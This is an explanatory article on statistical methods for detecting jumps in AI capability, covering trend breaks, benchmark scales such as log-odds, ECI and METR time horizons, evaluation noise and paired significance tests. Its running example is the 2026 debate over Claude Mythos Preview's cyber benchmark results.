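# Detecting jumps in AI capability and misuse after a model is trained or released

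## What a capability jump is, and why people test for one

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that exceeds what their earlier rate of progress predicted. In April 2026, people publicly disagreed about whether one had just happened. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws and kept from general release. Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, thought it only "incrementally better" than recent models, and Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, saw "solid incremental progress".

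Both sides relied partly on the same numbers. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known software flaws from descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 83%, and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. Anthropic presented the gap as a substantial difference, while Newport presented it as ordinary progress. Neither gave the score that the old rate of progress would have produced by April, so the 16-point gain alone doesn't show whether progress had sped up.

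### The basic terms

CyberGym is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way so that different models' scores are comparable. The trend is a line or curve through the scores of successive models, plotted by date. Analysts often fit it only to frontier models, those that outscored every earlier model when they appeared, because a small, cheap model released in March doesn't show the best that anyone could do that month.

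The event is the training run, update or release whose effect is being tested, and the date the analyst assigns to it. The counterfactual is what the score would have been without the event. Analysts can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it, usually by extending the earlier trend past the event's date.

This reasoning is standard in public health, where it is called interrupted time series analysis. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) use the example of Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in indoor public places. They fit a trend to monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events before the ban, extend it past the ban, and compare it with the admissions that followed. They also warn about confounders, which are other things that change at about the same time and affect the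 same outcome. Italian hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and a new test can change the number of recorded cases even if the number of sick people stays the same. The same problem arises in AI when a new model arrives together with better tools or a larger budget for each task.

People can disagree about what belongs in the counterfactual. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, judged that Mythos Preview did not break the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and the model's larger size. But he counted Anthropic's new ability to make use of that size as, in effect, a trend break. So whether Mythos Preview broke the trend depends on whether the counterfactual includes the larger size.

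### Three shapes and one equation

Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and scores on some index rise by 2 points a month. Just after releasing the month-9 model, the developer adopts a new training method. This change is the event, dated month 9. The next model scores 130, above the 124 expected from the old trend. Here are three ways the series might continue.

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
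|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 | 136 | 142 |
| Level shift | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 130 | 136 | 142 | 148 |
| Slope change | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 130 | 142 | 154 | 166 |
| One-off outlier | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 130 | 130 | 136 | 142 |

A level shift is a one-off rise after which progress continues at its old rate. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) defines it as a permanent step change, and in the table the scores stay 6 points above the counterfactual. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, here from 2 points a month to 4, which widens the gap from 6 points to 24. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) describes a one-off outlier as an isolated spike. In the table, the month-12 score is high and all later scores fall back on the old line. A lucky run or a leaked answer key could cause an outlier.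 Outliers are easy to miss in a trend that includes only frontier models, because the month-15 model only ties with its predecessor and is therefore left out of the data.

One equation covers all of these cases:

score = a + b·t + d·(after event) + g·(time since event) + error

Here t is the number of months since the series began, a is the score at the start (100) and b is the old rate of progress (2 points a month). "After event" is 0 up to the event and 1 from then on. "Time since event" is 0 up to the event and then counts the months. The first two terms, a + b·t, give the counterfactual. The level shift is d, in points, and the slope change is g, in extra points per month. The level-shift row has d = 6 and g = 0, and the slope-change row has d = 0 and g = 2. Both d and g can be nonzero in the same series. A one-off outlier is a large error at a single date, so it can be described with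 d and g both at 0.

The last clock has to start at the event, and published work often gets this wrong. Lopez Bernal and colleagues first printed the equation with time counted from the start of the series in both places, then corrected it in a *Corrigendum* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020). *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two versions produce the same lines but give d different meanings. In the slope-change row, the line after the event is 82 + 4t. An analyst who counts from month 0 would therefore get d = 82 − 100 = −18, and might report that the new training method caused an immediate 18-point drop, when the true level shift is zero. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, a survey of research on the use of medicines, found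 this mistake in 15 of the 60 studies that printed and explained their equation.

### Why one new score cannot settle the shape

All three altered rows of the table show 130 at month 12. Put that score into the equation, with three months since the event, and what remains is

6 = d + 3g + error.

That is one equation with three unknowns. A level shift of 6 alone satisfies it, as does a slope change of 2 alone or an error of 6 alone. Combinations also work, such as a level shift of 3 with a slope change of 1, or a level shift of 12 followed by slower progress than before (g = −2). If the analyst dates the event to the release of the month-12 model, time since event is zero for that model, so g drops out of the equation and the score gives no information about the slope change.

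Statistical software has the same problem. The documentation of IMSL, a library of numerical routines, describes a method by Chen and Liu (1993) that sorts unusual points in a series into level shifts, one-off outliers and two other types. The method cannot classify an unusual point at the end of the series, so the routine labels it as unidentifiable. An unusual result from the latest frontier model would get this label, because the latest model is always the last point.

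An interrupted time series needs at least two observations on each side of the event, according to van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024) in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*. They studied the mathematics scores of Dutch schoolchildren around two COVID lockdowns. Only one test fell between the lockdowns, so they could not estimate a separate slope for that interval. Two observations would still be too few to estimate the size of the error, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points.

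Later data help a good deal but never prove a shape. *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (2026) points out that several different outlier processes can always generate the same series. For instance, the level-shift row can also be read as a run of one-off outliers of exactly 6 points each, one for every model from month 12 onwards. People reasonably reject that reading as far-fetched, but this is a judgement about plausibility. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to choose the expected shape beforehand, from what they know of the mechanism, because picking whichever shape fits best makes them more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

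The shape of a jump matters because it changes when models are expected to reach a dangerous ability. Suppose a score of 160 marks that ability. On the old trend, models reach it in month 30. After a level shift of 6 points, they reach it in month 27. With the slope change, they reach it in the middle of month 19. A one-off outlier leaves the date at month 30. In 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded forecasts of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

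### Steady ability and sudden effects

Steady progress can look like a jump if a benchmark only registers ability above a certain threshold. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point about Mythos Preview, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. If an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year, a benchmark made up of tasks that require an IQ of 120 will show 0% for nineteen years and 100% in year 20, even though the AI improved no more that year than in any other. Alexander thought the talk of a sudden leap in hacking was an example of this. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and people had remarked on the progress along the way.

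A small improvement on each step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long task, because one failed step spoils the whole. If an attack needs 32 steps in a row, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, then at 90% per step it finishes 0.9³², or about 3%, of its attempts. At 97% per step it finishes 38%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a similar case, a simulated attack on a company network that also has 32 steps. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end, while Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third, but no model had finished the attack before.

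Mowshowitz accepts that any straight line becomes a sudden step if one asks only whether it has passed 10. But he replies that sometimes the tasks above that threshold are the ones that matter, and then the effect on the world is sudden even if the underlying ability grows smoothly. He borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which each rung of a ladder holds five times as much gold as the one below, but one rung kills everyone and nobody knows which. Replacing the rungs with a smooth ramp would not make the climb much safer.

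The two arguments are compatible, since Alexander's concerns forecasting and Mowshowitz's concerns consequences. Someone tracking the IQ score in Alexander's example could have predicted the jump in year 20, while someone tracking only the pass rate would have had no warning, which is a strong reason to measure the underlying ability. But the forecast works only if somebody knows that the threshold is 120. Nobody knows the equivalent number for real harms, and Mowshowitz's objection is strongest there. He also disagreed with Alexander on the facts, arguing that Mythos Preview was an unexpectedly large gain in the underlying ability as well.

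Practical effects can also jump without a jump in capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious software flaws on public record from 21 organisations, and found that the count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model to organisations searching for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. A real gain in capability can also change little outside the laboratory. The network in AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were calmer than officials.

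### Who needs the answer

Developers need to test for capability jumps because some of them have tied their safety rules to capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies if AI automates enough research to speed up AI progress dramatically, roughly by fitting two years' worth into one. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic treats a test for faster general progress as a way of ruling this out. If the test does find that progress has accelerated, the company still has to find out why. This kind of threshold mostly concerns general capability, g. Release decisions depend more on what a model can do now than on the trend. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview's skill at turning flaws into working attacks was a main reason for restricting access to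 it.

Evaluators such as AISI estimate the rate of AI progress so that governments can prepare. Governments acted on the claims about Mythos Preview. Officials in several countries met with banks, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. Regulators need to know whether they are dealing with one exceptional model or with faster progress in all future models. Security defenders care most about practical effects. Epoch AI expects that wide access to abilities like those claimed for Mythos Preview would force defenders to repair flaws much faster than they do now. How soon they must be ready depends on when other developers, and then attackers, catch up.

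### What can imitate a jump or hide one

The scale, sampling noise, a changed test or a poor forecast can mislead all of these people. A pass mark is one problem with the scale. Another is saturation, when models score so close to the achievable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI found that several of the benchmarks in early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which hid a real difference between the models.

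Sampling noise comes from testing on a limited number of tasks and attempts. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. As for changed tests, while evaluating Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered a software bug that had been limiting how much text some models could take in at once. It had to rerun Opus 4.6 before it could compare that model with Mythos Preview.

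A poor forecast is misleading even when every score is correct. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8 times at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one. A model that could reliably complete tasks four times as long as models could a year earlier would therefore be well ahead of the first forecast and well behind the second.

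## Choosing a scale on which progress can be compared

The choice of scale can create or hide a jump, even without sampling noise or a poor forecast. In a ten-step version of the earlier 32-step attack, for example, one failed step makes the whole task fail.

| Success on each step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Suppose these four models were released a year apart. A correct plot of success per step would show progress slowing down, with gains of 10 points, then 5, then 4. An equally correct plot of finished tasks would show it speeding up, with gains of roughly 24, 25 and 30 points.

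### The debate over emergent abilities

AI researchers met this problem earlier, when comparing models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at several sizes before its scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

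Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the grading had caused the jump. An answer earned credit only if every digit was right, so each problem worked like the ten-step task. When they counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's scores improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two grading rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

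Wei answered that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that a close answer is no use. Du and colleagues raised a stronger objection to the grading explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On several benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until their training loss (their average error in predicting text) fell below a certain value, even under smoother grading rules. So all-or-nothing grading explains many sudden rises, but probably not all of them. An analyst who finds a sudden rise should regrade the same answers with partial credit and check whether the rise remains.

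### Percent correct and log-odds

Percent correct is the usual scale, but it compresses differences near 0% and 100%. A model at 98% can gain at most 2 points, however much it improves. Log-odds spread out the scores near both ends. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the number of successes per failure. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3.

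The choice of scale can change which of two gains looks larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own in March and in October. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The shorter tasks gained slightly more in percentage points (23 versus 22), but the longer tasks gained more in log-odds (1.28 versus 1.05).

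Log-odds have two weaknesses. Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, and the same improvement can still produce different gains on different tests. Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% is a gain of 0.81 in log-odds, but it raises success on the ten-step task from 11% to 35%, a gain of 1.49. A benchmark of ten-step tasks would therefore show nearly twice as much progress as one of single steps.

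### Item response theory and the ECI

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare people who sat different exams. Its usual formula is

probability = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here the probability is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the ability of the person or model, and b is the difficulty of the question. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. The slope a describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A person or model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% of the time if a is 2. The log-odds of success equal a(θ − b), so the theory corrects log-odds for each question's difficulty and sharpness.

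The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this formula to AI, treating each whole benchmark as one question. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few of those models had been tested on the same benchmarks, but the method can still compare them, as a small invented example shows.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
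|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | 95% | 50% |
| D | not tested | 88% |

1. Fix the zero and the unit by giving the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This is pure convention. Ho and colleagues use WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, for the purpose.
2. Convert the easy scores to log-odds. Model A has a capability of 0, B of 2 and C of 3.
3. Use B and C, which took both tests, to place the hard benchmark. From B to C, capability rises by 1 and the log-odds on the hard benchmark rise by 2 (from −2 to 0), so its slope is 2. C scores 50% on it, so its difficulty equals C's capability, 3.
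4. Place D. Its 88% is a log-odds of 2, so 2(θ − 3) = 2, and its capability is 4.

Models A and D end up 4 units apart even though they never took the same test. This result depends heavily on the scores of B and C. If C had scored 98% on the easy benchmark instead of 95%, the same calculation would put D at about 5.8. Real data contain many more overlaps, and the computer fits every capability, difficulty and slope together by least squares, so a single score affects the result far less. To keep enough overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

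On one version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and frontier models gained about 0.55 a year. The public version uses a different zero point and unit, so GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with a 10% higher ECI can't meaningfully be called 10% more capable. Anthropic computes its own version of the index, the AECI.

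A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer's rank therefore depends partly on how many coding benchmarks the index includes.

### Time horizon

Time horizon measures difficulty in human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. They worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, mostly in software, and averages their successful times. Where it has no times, it estimates them. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*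 (2026) sets out:

probability of success = logistic(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by model instead of by task. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. With β at 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

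A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, or that it succeeds half the time on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

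The fitted curve can distort a model's horizon, because results at one task length affect the whole curve. When METR edited the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The original failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. The fit can also make a horizon too short. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed all the tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

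### Saturation and the shortage of hard tasks

A benchmark may saturate below 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that frontier models have therefore scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

An analyst who knows a benchmark's floor and ceiling can account for them by replacing the log-odds with ln((score − floor)/(ceiling − score)). The floor of a four-option test is 25%, the score from guessing. With a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 88% to 92% is then a gain of 0.47. With a ceiling of 93.5%, the same rise is a gain of 1.36, almost three times as large. A small error in the estimated ceiling would change the result again, so it is safer to drop a benchmark near saturation than to correct it.

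A time-horizon suite saturates differently, because once a model solves the longest tasks, nothing puts an upper limit on its horizon and the estimate becomes more uncertain. By early 2026, METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

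Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success instead of 50%. The tasks were long enough for that, since 80% horizons were still far below 16 hours. But the 80% horizon depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

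In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's tests now include far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On these tasks, the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one working week, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older suite. However, in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, so the one-week horizon on METR's tasks does not apply to every kind of task.

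Longer tasks are expensive to time because METR pays people at least $50 an hour. One person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few programmers can spare a month. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* predicts that building and timing tasks will become exponentially harder, until the original form of the measure is no longer worth maintaining. Some analysts already substitute assumptions for long tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the analysts added ten imaginary ones, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That assumption largely determines the upper limit of the resulting estimate.

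### Whether a unit means the same everywhere

To say that progress has sped up, an analyst needs a unit that represents the same amount of capability at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and no AI scale is known to have one. The ECI's units come from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity. Another S-shaped curve could fit the same scores about as well and rank the models in much the same order, but with different gaps between them.

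Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability on their index. This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Each extra unit of C multiplies the horizon by 40, so a straight line on the index is an exponential curve in time horizon. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) was larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The same step was a gain of 1.3 doublings, and the scores alone don't establish which description is right.

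The tests have changed along with the models. In 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Benchmark designers turned to mathematics, coding and problems with many steps. Those subjects suit the new models, so adding them to an index can make its trend steeper. The new tests may also separate models more sharply, as the ten-step task does. In the invented example, models B, C and D progress steadily from 2 to 3 to 4. If the analyst had wrongly given the hard benchmark a slope of 1, D would have scored 5, and progress would have seemed to speed up. The ECI estimates slopes to avoid this error, but it assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. METR's suite has a similar change in task type, from software actions that take seconds to longer tasks with many steps.

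A fixed, smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it cannot create or remove a sudden step or corner at one date. A gradual acceleration may therefore come from the units alone, but an abrupt break needs another explanation, either in the models or in a join between tests. With only a dozen noisy scores, however, a corner and a curve can look alike. An analyst can check for a join by recomputing the index from benchmarks that existed before the break, although those are also the most likely to have saturated.

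The choice of curve matters little when measuring seven years of progress, but it can leave it unclear whether the latest model jumped. Reasonable alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 of a doubling, and METR found that most other models' horizons changed less. That is small compared with the more than 14 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but it is nearly half of the 1.3 doublings between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

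When two scales show the same change, a fault in only one of them is a less likely explanation. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon grows about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and the ECI also begins to rise faster in 2024. The ECI doesn't use METR's human timings, so errors in those timings cannot affect it, and errors in linking benchmarks cannot affect METR's horizons. The two scales could still share a fault, because both fit logistic curves to many of the same models and both rely heavily on problems that a computer can grade. Developers train models on such problems, so both scales could rise faster than ability at work that nobody can grade automatically. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

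Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A single benchmark explained a median of 62%. This high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two scores that rise year after year will correlate strongly, even if they leave their trends at different times. To detect a jump, an analyst has to compare the departures from trend, and these can differ. Mythos Preview's time horizon alarmed many observers, but Marcus pointed to a graph on which the model lay close to the old ECI trend. One possible reason is that the model improved more at software, which makes up METR's suite, than at the other subjects in the ECI.

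## Measuring the difference between two models and its error

A model's score can also depart from its trend by chance. Suppose an old model solves 300 of 500 questions (60%) and a new one solves 325 (65%). How strongly the 5-point gain suggests a real improvement depends on how much the two scores would vary if someone repeated the test.

### Sources of noise in one score

One way to repeat a test is to write 500 new questions of the same kind. Some sets would happen to suit the model better than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one sample and the score on the whole pool:

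standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a model's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The old model answered 60% of 500 questions correctly, so its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 55.7% to 64.3%.

The other way is to run the same questions again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers differ from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) and temperature (the setting that controls randomness), running each ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied about as much at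 a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness but in practice leaves rounding errors in the hardware. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature zero. In *EvoWeb* (2026), another web-development benchmark, the grades of two recent frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, had a standard deviation of about 0.025 between runs, while the two models were only 0.001 apart.

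When a model answers each question once, the formula above already covers both the noise between runs and the noise from the choice of questions. One combination that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 34.4%, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points under the formula. Its ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Variances add, so the choice of questions accounts for √(2.1² − 1.5²), which is also about 1.5 points. Averaging many runs would remove the variance between runs, about half of the total, but not the variance from the choice of questions. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that some evaluators report only the spread between runs, which leaves out the noise from the choice of questions.

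Grading by another AI model adds noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) accounted for the variation from the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, because the same grader marks all of them.

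### Related questions and small test sets

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text or take many tasks from one piece of software. Suppose the 500 questions come in 50 groups of ten, and the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. The test then contains only 50 independent observations, and the standard error is 6.9 points instead of 2.2. Most cases lie between these extremes. Miller's clustered standard error handles them by adding a term for questions in the same group:

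clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the clustered error is larger than SE. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered error of 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary one of 0.44.

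Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a shortcut formula for planning tests. It predicts that the error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) when each group has m questions and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation for a test of 100 problems was 2.7 points if each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points if they came from ten templates. The formula predicts a factor of 2.8, but the true factor was about 3.5 because the formula wrongly assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Coding tasks from the same software project are much less alike than problems from the same template. Taking 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation by 25%, about as much as cutting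 the test to 26 random tasks would.

Estimating clustered errors reliably takes a fair number of groups. When Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole projects, intervals meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time did so 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. To fix this, Qiu estimates ρ from other models' results on the same benchmark.

Miller's intervals are also unreliable for small test sets, because they rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. A model that solves 20 out of 20 questions gets an interval of zero width, which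 wrongly implies that its true score is certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which put that model's true score between about 84% and 100%. These methods require nothing extra and agree with the usual formula on large tests, so there is little reason not to use them.

### Comparing the same questions in pairs

If the old and new models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would combine the errors of both scores as √(2.2² + 2.1²), or 3.1 points. The 5-point gain is 1.6 times that (z = 1.6). Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time, so most analysts would not call the gain significant.

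But both models answered the same questions, and a hard set lowers both scores. A table of the individual results uses this information.

| | New model solves | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 270 | 30 |
| Old model fails | 55 | 145 |

The models agree on 415 questions, which don't help to show which model is better. On the other 85, two equally good models would win about equally often, like heads and tails. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split is from even:

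chi-squared = (55 − 30)²/(55 + 30) = 7.4

A value this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.007 (0.009 using exact coin-toss probabilities). The standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points, and the 95% interval for the gain is 1.4 to 8.6 points.

An outside analyst who has only the two published scores cannot run this test, because the scores don't show how many questions the models disagreed on. The scores would still be 60% and 65% if the new model had solved 130 questions that the old model failed, and failed 105 that the old model solved. Chi-squared would then be 2.7 and the probability 0.10, as in the unpaired comparison, because two models whose successes were unrelated would be expected to disagree on 235 questions. For questions in groups, Miller gives a clustered version of the paired error.

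Pairing works best when combined with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

An analyst can also work out in advance whether a test is large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula requires

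n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

where v is the variance of the difference on a single question. In the example v is about 0.17, the share of questions on which the models disagree. Detecting a 3-point gain would take nearly 1,500 questions, and 500 questions can reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more.

A significant gain does not by itself show a jump, because McNemar's test compares the gain with zero, not with the earlier trend. If that trend predicted 3 points of a 5-point gain, the surplus is 2 points, which is barely more than one standard error, and the forecast has its own error. Noise matters far less for Claude Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym. If the tasks are independent, that lead is about ten standard errors, even without pairing the two models' results on each task.

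### A test for models that get worse

McNemar's test can detect very small changes if the benchmark is large. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, an Amazon paper presented at the ICLR conference, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used it to build a tool that checks whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. They count the questions whose result changed between right and wrong, then calculate the exact probability that at least as many would change to wrong if both directions were equally likely. The test is one-sided because they only want to detect damage.

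They ran versions of Llama and Mistral models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. Four versions differed from the original Llama only in ways that should not matter, such as a plain rerun or different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of their results still flipped, and the test correctly flagged none of the four versions. It flagged several models that stored their numbers less precisely, including one whose score had dropped by only 0.3 points.

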